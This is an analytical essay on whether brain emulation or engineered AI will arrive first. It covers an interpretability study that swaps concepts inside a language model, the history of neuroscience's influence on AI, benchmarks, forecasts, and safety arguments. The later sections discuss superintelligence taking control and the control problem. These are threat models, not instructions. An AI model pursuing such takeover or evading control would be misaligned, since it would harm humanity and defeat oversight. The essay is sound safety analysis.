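Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a parallel with the cortex in how a trained network processes information. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, outside awareness. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that sends it to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long axons form this workspace, mostly in the frontal and parietal cortex. In their version, entry is sudden and all-or-none, an event they call ignition.

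The Anthropic team began with one feature of conscious information, which is that people can report it. They measured how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the words that the model might produce at that point or later, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final activity) ÷ ∂(activity in this layer)

Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction in the layer's activity for each word in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity. The team calls the patterns made by combining small numbers of these directions the "J-space".

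They then tested whether these few directions did more than prepare words for output, mostly in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Property of a workspace | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then replace "soccer" with "rugby" inside it | It says it thought of rugby |
| Control | Ask it to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appear inside it |
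| Reasoning | Replace "spider" with "ant" while it works out how many legs the animal that spins webs has | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Flexible use | Replace one concept, such as France, in prompts that ask different things about it | The expected answer comes first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger replacement |
| Selectivity | Replace "Spanish" with "French" while it reads a Spanish passage | It names a French author but continues the passage in Spanish |

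In a larger version of the reasoning test, the replacement produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of cases. The team also split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Replacing the inside part changed what the model reported in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part, even though the outside part contained about 93 per cent of the variation.

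When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space directions across a wide band of layers, the model lost almost all ability to answer questions that require two steps of reasoning. It could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative. It did much better at arithmetic when it could write out its working, which supports the idea that writing partly replaces an internal loop.

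The J-space also has some of the structure the theory predicts. It carries meaningful content between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. When the model processes a list of unrelated words, only about six are present in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer. Later parts of the network amplify J-space directions up to ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads (the separate units that perform attention within a layer) passes these directions from word to word. When the team disabled these heads, the model detected an artificially inserted concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

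To look for ignition, the team fed the model blends of two country names. Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about the point where the J-space begins to carry content, it switched sharply to one country or the other.

Anthropic published three invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a "landmark in consciousness research" but list several differences from the brain. The J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network, whereas they expect the brain to have specialised workspace neurons. The model also has no loops that keep it active without input. They first wrote that the paper had not shown ignition. The team later added a blending experiment, which only partly answers this objection. They would still like to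 see tests with stimuli of gradually increasing strength, such as images of increasing contrast.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Eleos AI, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form one connected system. The lens selects directions with a large effect on later output, so their wide influence isn't surprising, and it might come from many unrelated mechanisms. No one has shown that the rest of the network consists of specialised modules for a workspace to connect, either.

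Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong view on whether it deserves the name "global workspace". He expects something like it in any network that must calculate in several steps, because it is efficient for many circuits to read and write a concept in the same format.

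The harshest criticism came from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective). He argues that a measure built from the model's tendency to report things will naturally show that reportable things matter. He also points out that the researchers chose the upper boundary of the workspace after seeing the data, as they admit. He cites, cautiously, an early outside analysis of open models that didn't show the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5.

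The swapping experiments answer part of this well, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that replacing "spider" with "ant" will change a count of legs, or that replacing "Spanish" will leave the model writing in Spanish. Hoel's point about the boundaries is stronger, and Nanda's replication doesn't settle it, because a model can store intermediate results without having three distinct zones. The evidence therefore supports a shared working memory better than a full global workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether such a model has experiences.

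### Sorting the parallels

Marr's levels help show how closely these networks resemble the cortex. The origin of each similarity also matters. Engineers designed some into the networks, while others emerged unplanned during training. A few are redescriptions, in which someone showed that an existing mechanism could also be expressed in the language of neuroscience.

| Parallel | Level | Origin |
|---|---|---|
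| Simple units with adjustable connections | Implementation, very loosely | Designed in |
| Local errors in predictive coding networks | Algorithmic | Designed in, but only in research networks |
| Features that predict activity in the visual cortex | Algorithmic | Emerged in training |
| Grid-like codes in Whittington's transformer | Algorithmic | Emerged after researchers built in a way to track position |
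| Shared working memory for flexible reasoning | Computational and partly algorithmic | Emerged in training |
| Attention as recall from the hippocampus | Algorithmic | Redescription |
| Layers as the steps of a recurrent loop | Algorithmic | Redescription |
| Backpropagation as the cortex's way of learning | Algorithmic | Redescription, unless experiments confirm it |

The parallels that emerged in training are the most informative, because researchers didn't design them in. They suggest that some tasks lead very different systems to similar solutions. But they concern what a trained network does, not how it learns. Researchers either built in the similarities in how networks and brains learn or have not confirmed them in the cortex. If people learn faster than machines because the cortex has a better learning rule, a language model could have a working memory like ours and still lack that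 rule.

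## What the record of progress says about the order of arrival

Bostrom expects research on brain emulation to lead to brain-like AI before anyone finishes an emulation. AI builders have been able to read about the brain's circuits for more than 60 years, so their past work gives some idea of how much of this knowledge they use and how long they take to use it.

### What AI took from brain science

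*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) calls neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Its co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, so this isn't only the view of neuroscientists. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes AI's history as "borrowing ideas from neuroscience, squinting, and translating them into algorithms".

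Zador and colleagues' best example is the convolutional network. Hubel and Wiesel described simple cells in 1959. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a program based on their recordings. LeCun's team trained the first practical convolutional network in 1989, to read handwritten digits, and in 2012 a much larger one won the main image-recognition contest so easily that most of the field switched to neural networks. The idea took 21 years to become a program and 30 to become a useful one. Zador and colleagues suggest that the delay happened because few people worked in both fields. Limited computing power was probably at least as important, since the 2012 network needed graphics processors and over a million labelled photographs.

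Samuel Gershman of Harvard, the leading sceptic, accepts in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) that the visual cortex inspired these networks, but points out that they contradicted the biology from the start. A convolutional layer assumes that its units are shifted copies of one another, but Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper reported simple cells of varying shapes, with receptive fields (the patch of the visual field a cell responds to) between 4 and 10 degrees wide.

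The inaccurate assumption turned out to be very useful. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a filter five pixels wide fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. A shared filter has 25 weights to learn, while a separate filter for each position would need

576 × 25 = 14,400

Biology suggested looking for small patterns and then combining them, and engineers added the sharing that made this cheap to learn.

In reinforcement learning, engineers found the algorithm before neuroscientists found it in the brain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted both to explain how animals learn and to build machines that learn. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton set out in 1988, a program estimates V(s), the total reward it expects from situation s onwards, and corrects the estimate using the error

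δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a light comes on and then an animal gets juice worth 1, with γ set to 1 for simplicity. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. Once it learns that the light means juice, the light produces an error of 1 and the juice produces none. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

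Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. They fire when juice is unexpected, fire at the signal instead once it reliably predicts the juice, and go quiet when expected juice doesn't come. But he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the connection to Sutton's algorithm in 1997, nine years after the algorithm itself was published.

Hassabis and colleagues nonetheless credit brain science with contributing to TD learning, because they count the study of animal behaviour as part of brain science. They stress second-order conditioning. If an animal has learned that a bell means food, and a light then comes on before the bell, the animal starts to respond to the light even if the light never comes with food. TD learning explains this, because V(bell) can train V(light) without any reward. Gershman replies that Sutton and Barto wrote about conditioning in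 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same experiments, but had the TD algorithm only the second time. If the experiments had been a powerful source of ideas, he argues, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. This shows that the experiments weren't enough to produce the algorithm, but Sutton might still have needed them to find it.

Hassabis's team makes a stronger claim about experience replay. DeepMind's program for Atari games stored moments from past play and trained on them again later, and the team says theories of how the hippocampus teaches the neocortex directly inspired this. DeepMind's researchers may well have chosen the technique with the hippocampus in mind, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced it in 1992, three years before the 1995 theory the team cites.

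### What AI developed without it

Neuroscience contributed much less to the transformer. Engineers at Google published it in June 2017, a few weeks before Hassabis's review. Earlier language models had recurrent loops, one of the cortex's most obvious features. The Google team removed them because loops force a computer to process words one after another, whereas attention can process all the words in a training text at once.

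Zador's group says that the brain's attention loosely inspired attention in neural networks. Hassabis's review describes a good example, networks that take in an image one part at a time, as eyes do. But a transformer's attention is a different mechanism. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, although sympathetic to brain-inspired AI, states that nobody derived transformer attention from brain circuits.

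Training on large amounts of text also came from outside neuroscience. Around 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used next-letter prediction to measure how much information English contains. Companies decided to build larger models after researchers plotted how the loss fell as model size and training data grew.

The 2026 LessWrong memo that estimated the cost of running an emulation sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. It lists two as strongly influenced (the neural network itself and the convolutional network), five as weakly influenced and 13 as not influenced. An AI model wrote most of this part of the memo, and some entries are disputable. For example, the memo lists no influence on dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, but Hassabis's team says the randomness of real neurons motivated it.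 Even if several entries were reclassified, the strong influences would all be old. Zador's group, which argues for the opposite conclusion, also acknowledges that recent borrowing often relies on findings from decades ago.

The knowledge that brains are networks may be neuroscience's largest contribution to AI, and such a list understates it. In the 1980s most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols. According to Hassabis's review, a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first saw what backpropagation could mean for intelligence, and they worked on networks partly because of what they knew about the brain. Zhi-Hua Zhou, a computer scientist, says in *Inspired, but not mimicking* that AI researchers mainly get "directional inspirations" from neuroscience and have to use mathematics and engineering for the rest. This fits the history well, since knowing that brains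 are networks was enough to make neural networks worth decades of work, even without a wiring diagram.

The record therefore only partly supports the spillover argument. Findings about the brain have reached AI builders, but slowly, and engineers have changed them heavily. An emulation project would probably give AI companies useful ideas too, and these companies, with far more money than the laboratories of 1959, could test them within weeks. But the advances since 2017 suggest that engineered AI could come first even without such ideas.

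Gershman also thinks that most ideas have gone from engineering to neuroscience. Recent connectomics supports him, since PATHFINDER and other neuron-tracing software are built with deep learning. Better AI should therefore bring brain emulation closer.

### The two fields in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

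METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Someone also has to check the work of a model that succeeds half the time.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's tests, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games) that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7 per cent score is fairer for comparing models, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

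A third measure is how much AI research AI systems can do. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company's own models made these ratings. The results were less favourable in an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

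All of these tests take place on a computer, so they provide little evidence about a main claim of Zador's group, that most of the work towards general AI lies in matching animals' perception and movement. The group argued that human-level thought would then be a smaller step. It proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass if nobody could tell its dam-building from a real beaver's. Language models have since moved a long way towards human-level thought without first matching animals' perception and movement. AGI that only has to do office work may never need an animal's physical skills, but the group's argument would not be refuted if the definition of AGI includes physical work.

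In brain emulation, the best model of a complete brain simulates a fruit fly's. That model cannot learn and has no body. Nobody has yet mapped all the connections in a mouse's brain.

Measurements of living brains are also improving, but on a different timescale. According to the essay for Asimov Press, the rate at which researchers can record from neurons has grown about 1,000-fold in 40 years, which means it has doubled roughly every four years. By the essay's figures, the best recordings now take about 20 million measurements a second, and a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion. The remaining gap is a factor of 700, or about 9.5 more doublings:

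9.5 × 4 = 38 years

That would be the mid-2060s. Starting instead from the million-neuron recording, which was made at only twice a second, moves the date to the late 2070s. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, is less hopeful than the mid-2060s date would suggest and thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not happen until late this century, "if at all". Emulation itself could arrive sooner than these dates, but that depends heavily on whether researchers learn to infer activity from structure, as Zanichelli's team hopes.

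### Money and people

Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the world who work on brain emulation. OpenAI alone employs several times as many. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion in ten years on basic neuroscience, excluding medical research on the brain. By comparison, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year. The ratio of yearly spending is

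725 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 900

This comparison exaggerates the difference in research effort, because the companies' figure is mostly for data centres that also run shops, advertising and customers' software. But most basic neuroscience has nothing to do with emulation, which receives only tens of millions of dollars a year, according to a guess in the LessWrong memo.

More money would help. It could pay for thousands of microscopes, and nobody has tried emulation with a budget like an AI company's. But past spending gives reason for caution. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with about €1 billion for a decade, and it included goals related to those of Blue Brain, an earlier attempt to simulate a rodent's brain. It produced useful tools and data, but Schons writes that several of the original goals proved harder than expected. More funding can speed up scanning, but it can't be relied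 on to reveal the rules by which neurons learn.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasts for the two technologies are hard to compare because people define AGI differently. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on forecasts from a panel of experts and from people with strong records of predicting world events. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has separate questions on a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI.

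*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives the most detailed forecast for emulation. Schons gave a looser one a decade later.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, a common-sense language test and a school maths exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well in exams and programming | October 2032 |
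| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Sandberg | The technology exists to emulate one human brain in real time | 2064, if ever |
| Asimov Press (Schons) | A human brain runs on a computer and behaves like the original in a virtual body | "Likely in the next few decades" |

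Much of the gap between Metaculus and the institute comes from the word "every". A system could pass a list of exams years before it outperformed the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and architects at their whole jobs. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

AI Futures, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, works from trends. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace continued from 16 hours in March 2026, models would reach a working month of about 167 hours in

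log₂(167 ÷ 16) × 4 to 4.5 ≈ 14 to 15 months

and a working year of 2,000 hours in 28 to 31 months, during the second half of 2028. That is a simple extension of the trend beyond the point where METR trusts its own measurements. It also describes success half the time on well-defined tasks, which is less than AGI by any of the definitions in the table.

People often quote Sandberg's date without its conditions. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, emulation arrives in the first year that hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

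The program drew each date at random from a range that Sandberg thought reasonable. Serious work on scanning starts between 2014 and 2044 and takes ten years, give or take ten. The time needed to turn scans into a working model varies much more widely. The computing required depends on the model's level of detail, which is centred on electrophysiology (level 5 of the 2008 roadmap), and the project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computers.

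Of the simulated futures that produced a brain emulation, half did so by 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. When Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, the median moved to 2059 and the share before 2040 rose to 10 per cent, but about half of the futures never had enough computing power. He warns that the result is largely a combination of his own guesses.

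Sandberg's guess about hardware now looks too pessimistic. Hardware was the last thing to arrive in 56 per cent of his simulated futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. But 34,000 H100s could store a detailed brain model with fixed synapses, and at about $30,000 each they would cost roughly $1 billion, the top of his budget. If hardware is already nearly good enough, his predicted date should move earlier. It is hard to know how far, because it would then depend mostly on neuroscience, which he calls the hardest part to estimate.

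Even the most cautious AGI forecast in the table favours engineered AI. The institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of their panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, with an even chance of 2050 or earlier if so. In Sandberg's main version, 80 per cent of futures ever had enough hardware, and a quarter of the successful ones came by 2053. Roughly,

AGI by 2050: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent

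emulation by 2053: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent

On these numbers, AGI is about twice as likely by mid-century. That leaves a real chance of the opposite order, though a very small one if Metaculus's dates are used.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed several groups of experts for an older paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that they asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and people could choose more than one. Nobody among the 100 most-cited AI researchers chose whole brain emulation, but 46 per cent of participants at conferences on AGI did. The groups gave similar answers about the other approaches.

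This striking contrast is weak evidence about the order of arrival. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied. If a tenth of such researchers favoured emulation, a group of 29 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. People who attend AGI conferences are also more likely to have read about emulation and to be enthusiastic about it. An approach could also contribute a great deal without arriving first, for instance if its findings helped people build something else. Finally, the survey took place years before the transformer was introduced.

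More recent opinion leans the same way as the most-cited group. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* says researchers tend to think that the first AGI will not be an emulation. The main exception is Hanson, who as of 2024 still expected emulations to arrive before other kinds of cheap AGI. An expensive AGI could come first without contradicting him, but an emulation that occupies tens of thousands of graphics processors would not be cheap either.

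### What could reverse the order

Koene recommends emulation as a hedge in case engineered AI stalls, but the stall would have to be very long. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, as Metaculus forecasters expect, engineers would have to make no decisive progress for another 21 years before emulation had even a one-in-four chance under Sandberg's model. During those years brain-like AI would be the obvious alternative, and the scans and experiments that emulation needs would also help people build brain-like AI. A stall is therefore a better argument for brain-like AI, which is Byrnes's route, than for emulation, which is Hanson's.

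A moratorium on advanced AI could delay engineered and brain-like AI together. To reverse the order, it would have to allow neuroscience to continue and last until emulation was ready. That is a demanding condition if governments impose it before AI can do much of the research. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the agreement collapses. The chance that it survives for 20 years is

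0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

An emulation project would also use the large clusters of chips that a moratorium would probably restrict, so the agreement would need an exception for it. If the moratorium begins when AI is already good enough to speed up the science, the emulation project might need only a year or two.

A breakthrough in scanning is the least unlikely of the three, since costs are already falling. Schons puts the present cost of reconstructing a mouse neuron at over $1,000, and his target of $100 million for all 70 million neurons works out to about $1.40 each. But scanning was the last obstacle in only 8 per cent of Sandberg's futures. A cheap human connectome would give researchers an enormous map but no tested rules for how synapses change.

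A sudden advance in neuroscience would matter more. In Sandberg's model, this is the case in which emulation could arrive with little warning, after a long period of no apparent progress. If someone found that a few simple rules governed plasticity in every type of cell, and good scans already existed, the remaining work might go quickly. But developers could also use those rules immediately in brain-like AI, which needs no scan.

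### The lag after AGI

If AGI comes first, it could help to build an emulation. The LessWrong memo estimates that this would still take about a year or more. Its author assumes that very capable AI would make some of the slowest work, such as tracing neurons and correcting errors, almost free. What remains is physical work that thinking faster cannot remove:

1. Laboratories grow neurons and measure how they change with experience. Each batch takes one to three months to mature.
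2. Researchers scan at least one mouse, build a model of its brain and check that the model behaves and learns correctly.
3. They preserve, slice, expand and scan a human brain. The chemistry alone takes several weeks.
4. They build the human model and test it.

Most of these steps have to be done in order, because a mouse model means little without plausible rules for learning, and nobody should scan a person before the method works in mice. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic total, assuming roughly $10 billion of equipment and no serious failures, and more than a year as a more realistic one.

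Money can shorten the delay only so far, as the scan shows. By the memo's calculation, 16,000 light microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, though nobody has yet adapted this kind of microscope for the purpose. A three-month scan would need about 64,000, and the laboratory would still have to wait for the tissue to expand.

A year is closer to a lower limit than a forecast. No one knows how many experiments it would take to learn the rules of plasticity, and the memo's cost estimates range from about $100 million for a million measurements to $5–10 billion for a hundred million. Checking that an emulation still remembers and learns normally after six months takes at least six months if it runs at human speed. The one-year estimate also assumes AI well beyond human ability, but the first AGI might be no better than a good neuroscientist, and its owners might prefer to use it for something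 more profitable.

Even if emulation came several years after AGI, its date would still depend mainly on when AGI arrived. If AGI arrived in 2032 and people used it to develop emulation, the first human emulation could appear in the late 2030s, although Sandberg's main model gives only a 2.4 per cent chance of one before 2040.

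## What the order of arrival would change for safety

Much of the interest in which route arrives first comes from people who worry about safety. They expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and they fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity or take permanent control of its future. Bostrom calls the task of preventing this the control problem. If one route leads to machines that are easier to control, it might be worth speeding that route up. Emulation seems the natural choice, since a faithful copy of a decent person should also be decent.

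### Bostrom's ranking

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three possible advantages of emulations and has doubts about all of them.

Emulations might be easier to understand than engineered AI, because people have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. But nobody knows how a human mind would respond to changes meant to make it much smarter, whereas careful engineers could design an AI to be understandable from the start.

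Emulations might also have human motives. Bostrom thinks that capturing these could require a very accurate copy. *Superintelligence 27*, an online summary of this part of his book, adds that this might take more accuracy than an emulation needs to do useful work. If so, companies could put emulations to work before anyone could make a trustworthy one. Even a perfect copy might not be trustworthy, since people can be selfish and cruel, and few have been tested by a chance to take over the world.

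Finally, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence might be slower with emulations. They use computing power less efficiently, so there would be less spare hardware to drive a sudden jump. A slower rise would give people more time to correct mistakes, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, and Bostrom doubts that this would be good.

Suppose emulation is the best outcome, engineered AI the second best and brain-like AI the worst. A push for emulation could then backfire if the research led to brain-like AI first, when without the push engineered AI could have come first. Bostrom calls such a link between two technologies a "technology coupling". He presents the ranking as hypothetical, though he thinks there is reason to believe that brain-like AI would be worse than engineered AI.

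He gives his reason in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, his article for The Conversation. Programmers who borrow from the brain can succeed without understanding what they have built, like students who copy a classmate's exam answers, while those who work from first principles have to understand their system and might even prove theorems about how it will behave.

But Bostrom objects to brute computational force for the same reason, and the builders of today's large neural networks don't understand them in the way he wanted. His argument therefore favors carefully designed AI over brain-like AI, but gives little reason to favor current engineered AI over brain-like AI.

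### One dangerous transition or two

Emulations would not remove the need to deal with engineered AI. Bostrom expects mature AI to be more powerful than any emulation, so somebody would probably build it later. To compare the two orders, let

- r0 be the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent) if engineered AI comes first
- r1 be the chance of one during the transition to emulations
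- r2 be the chance of one during the later transition to engineered AI, if humanity has survived the arrival of emulations.

Emulation first is safer if

1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2) < r0

Take some invented numbers, with r0 at 20 per cent and r1 at 5 per cent. If emulations help so much that r2 falls to 10 per cent, the total risk is

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5 per cent

and emulation first is safer. If they help only a little and r2 is 18 per cent, the total is

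1 − (0.95 × 0.82) = 22.1 per cent

and engineered AI first is safer. The two orders are equally risky when r2 is about 15.8 per cent.

The more dangerous engineered AI is, the less emulations have to reduce that danger to be worth their own risk. If r0 were 50 per cent, r2 would only have to be below 47.4 per cent. If r0 were 5 per cent or less, emulations could not help. This fits *Superintelligence 27*, which lists pessimism about the control problem among the reasons to promote emulation. That summary concludes that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that the benefit is unclear once a second transition is counted.

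Bostrom gives two main reasons why r2 might be lower than r0. Fast and numerous emulations would be closer to the AI's level, so they might control it better than people could. The leading emulation project could also use its head start to make AI safe. With a six-month lead and emulations running 1,000 times faster than people, a typical speed in Hanson's forecasts, it would have 500 years of thinking time. But the 2026 LessWrong memo on emulation estimates that current connections between chips would limit emulations to about five times human speed, which would reduce the thinking time to two and a half years.

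The formula also leaves out the technology coupling, the possibility that a push for emulation leads to brain-like AI instead. Suppose the total risk is 14.5 per cent if the push leads to emulation, as above, and 25 per cent if it leads to brain-like AI. The push would then have to produce emulation at least 48 per cent of the time to be less risky than engineered AI, at 20 per cent. Progress so far gives little reason to expect odds that good.

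### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-like AI would be the least safe, but would rather have emulation before engineered AI. Builders of engineered AI have to work out both how to give it any chosen goal and how to specify values such as fairness. A working emulation would already have such values, to the extent that the original person did, and psychologists and psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies. Eth also thinks one bad emulation would be much less dangerous than one bad AI, since the world already had seven billion human-level minds and none had taken over.

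That comparison is weaker than it looks, because none of those people could copy themselves. But early emulations would each need tens of thousands of graphics processors, so they couldn't make many copies of themselves.

Eth thinks the main benefit would come later, when emulations of intelligent and ethical people worked on making engineered AI safe. They could also give an AI feedback on its behaviour much faster than biological people can. But he admits that the benefit depends on who gets copied. In the economy Hanson predicts, employers would choose emulations by how profitable they were. Such workers might be patient, careful and law-abiding, but fierce competition could lead firms to neglect safety.

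In Eth's view, safety follows a J-shaped curve as an AI becomes more like the brain. It falls at first, because the design becomes messier and harder to give chosen values. It rises steeply close to a full copy, because the copy has human values. The problem is how to reach a full copy without stopping at the less safe designs in between.

His answer is nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to measure what happens inside the cells of a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, since much of the brain's information processing happens at that scale. Builders of brain-like AI can improvise more and need probes less, so better probes should help emulation more.

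They would also make brain-like AI more likely to arrive before engineered AI, which is the wrong direction on Eth's curve. He replies that brain-like AI and emulation need similar technologies and will probably be ready at about the same time, so a small push could change which comes first. Brain-like and engineered AI will likely arrive further apart, so the same push would probably not reverse their order.

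Eth supports emulation only if pursuing it doesn't raise the chance that brain-like AI comes first, and probes might not meet that condition. Nobody has built them yet, but one of their best uses would be to measure how synapses change as an animal learns. Researchers would need those measurements to build an emulation, but also to work out the cortex's learning algorithm.

### Mapping the brain's innate drives

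Byrnes supports brain mapping for a different reason, one that doesn't depend on emulation coming first. He wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he places the innate drives, long before they understand the cortex. If they learn the cortex's algorithm first, people could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate, even if they wanted to.

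Byrnes thinks neuroscience is going in the opposite order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, whereas Byrnes wants to know how the brain decides that something is rewarding. The circuits behind hunger are well known because they matter for obesity, but few people study the circuits behind social feelings.

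Connectomes could help correct this imbalance. Byrnes expects more maps of the cortex to add little to what is known about its learning algorithm, partly because the literature on how the cortex is organised is already vast. He describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as hundreds of special-purpose circuits, which researchers have to trace one by one. Cheap maps would greatly speed this up, although researchers would still have to interpret them and do more experiments. Maps of human brains would be best, because our social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

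This goal is also much cheaper than a whole human connectome. The human hypothalamus has a volume of about 4,000 cubic millimetres, compared with 460 for a mouse brain. If a mouse connectome costs $100 million, as Schons hopes, the hypothalamus would cost

4,000 ÷ 460 × $100 million ≈ $870 million

The brainstem is several times larger, but both together are still a small part of the brain.

### The danger of a half-finished emulation

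The Effective Altruism Forum essay against emulation research holds that a true emulation would be very good for safety, because it could make itself smarter and then help to prevent a catastrophe. But the essay argues that researchers would first have to make partial brain emulations, such as an accurate model of how one neuron changes over days, and that AI companies could use these long before anyone had a complete human mind. It concludes that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, and that most projects that make progress would end up in that range.

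The author considers several ways to avoid this. A single secret project would have to prevent leaks for many years. A project that copied the brain without trying to understand it would still need to test models of small pieces of brain, and its tools would let others make such models too. A frozen emulation, which cannot learn, would keep the most dangerous algorithms hidden but would be little more useful than a language model.

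Researchers might also use machine learning to fill in whatever they couldn't measure. The author thinks this would weaken the main reason to trust an emulation. A copy with artificial learning rules could behave like the original for 30 seconds and then slowly turn into something else. Finding an algorithm that works is also easier than finding the one a human brain uses, so the machine could become capable well before it became humane.

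Byrnes and the essay's author disagree less than it first seems. Both fear that neuroscientists will reveal the cortex's learning algorithm, and the essay's author makes a hesitant exception for connectomics. A funder who accepted both arguments could pay for maps, especially of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but not for research on how cortical synapses learn. The two may be hard to separate in practice, since Eon, one of the connectomics groups Byrnes mentions, was working on both mapping and simulation.

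The size of the harm is also uncertain. The LessWrong memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. By the essay's reasoning, though, the past is a poor guide, because AI developers have had little knowledge of the brain to use. On this view, an emulation project becomes more dangerous as it succeeds. The essay's example is Flourish, a company with $500 million and a neuroscientist who wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

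### Too late and too expensive

The memo's own objection to emulation research is that the research would achieve very little. It predicts that emulations will arrive after AGI and cost too much to run to compete with it. An hour of work from an emulation running at up to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The memo forecasts that in 2027, 1 per cent of the world's AI chips could run either about 50 emulations or thousands of copies of an AI model.

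The author also doubts that people could trust brain emulations. Drugs and small genetic differences can change someone's personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be, in effect, drunk or insane. Researchers can inspect a language model's internal states far more easily than a brain's. They can also study human values by interviewing living people, which doesn't require destroying their brains.

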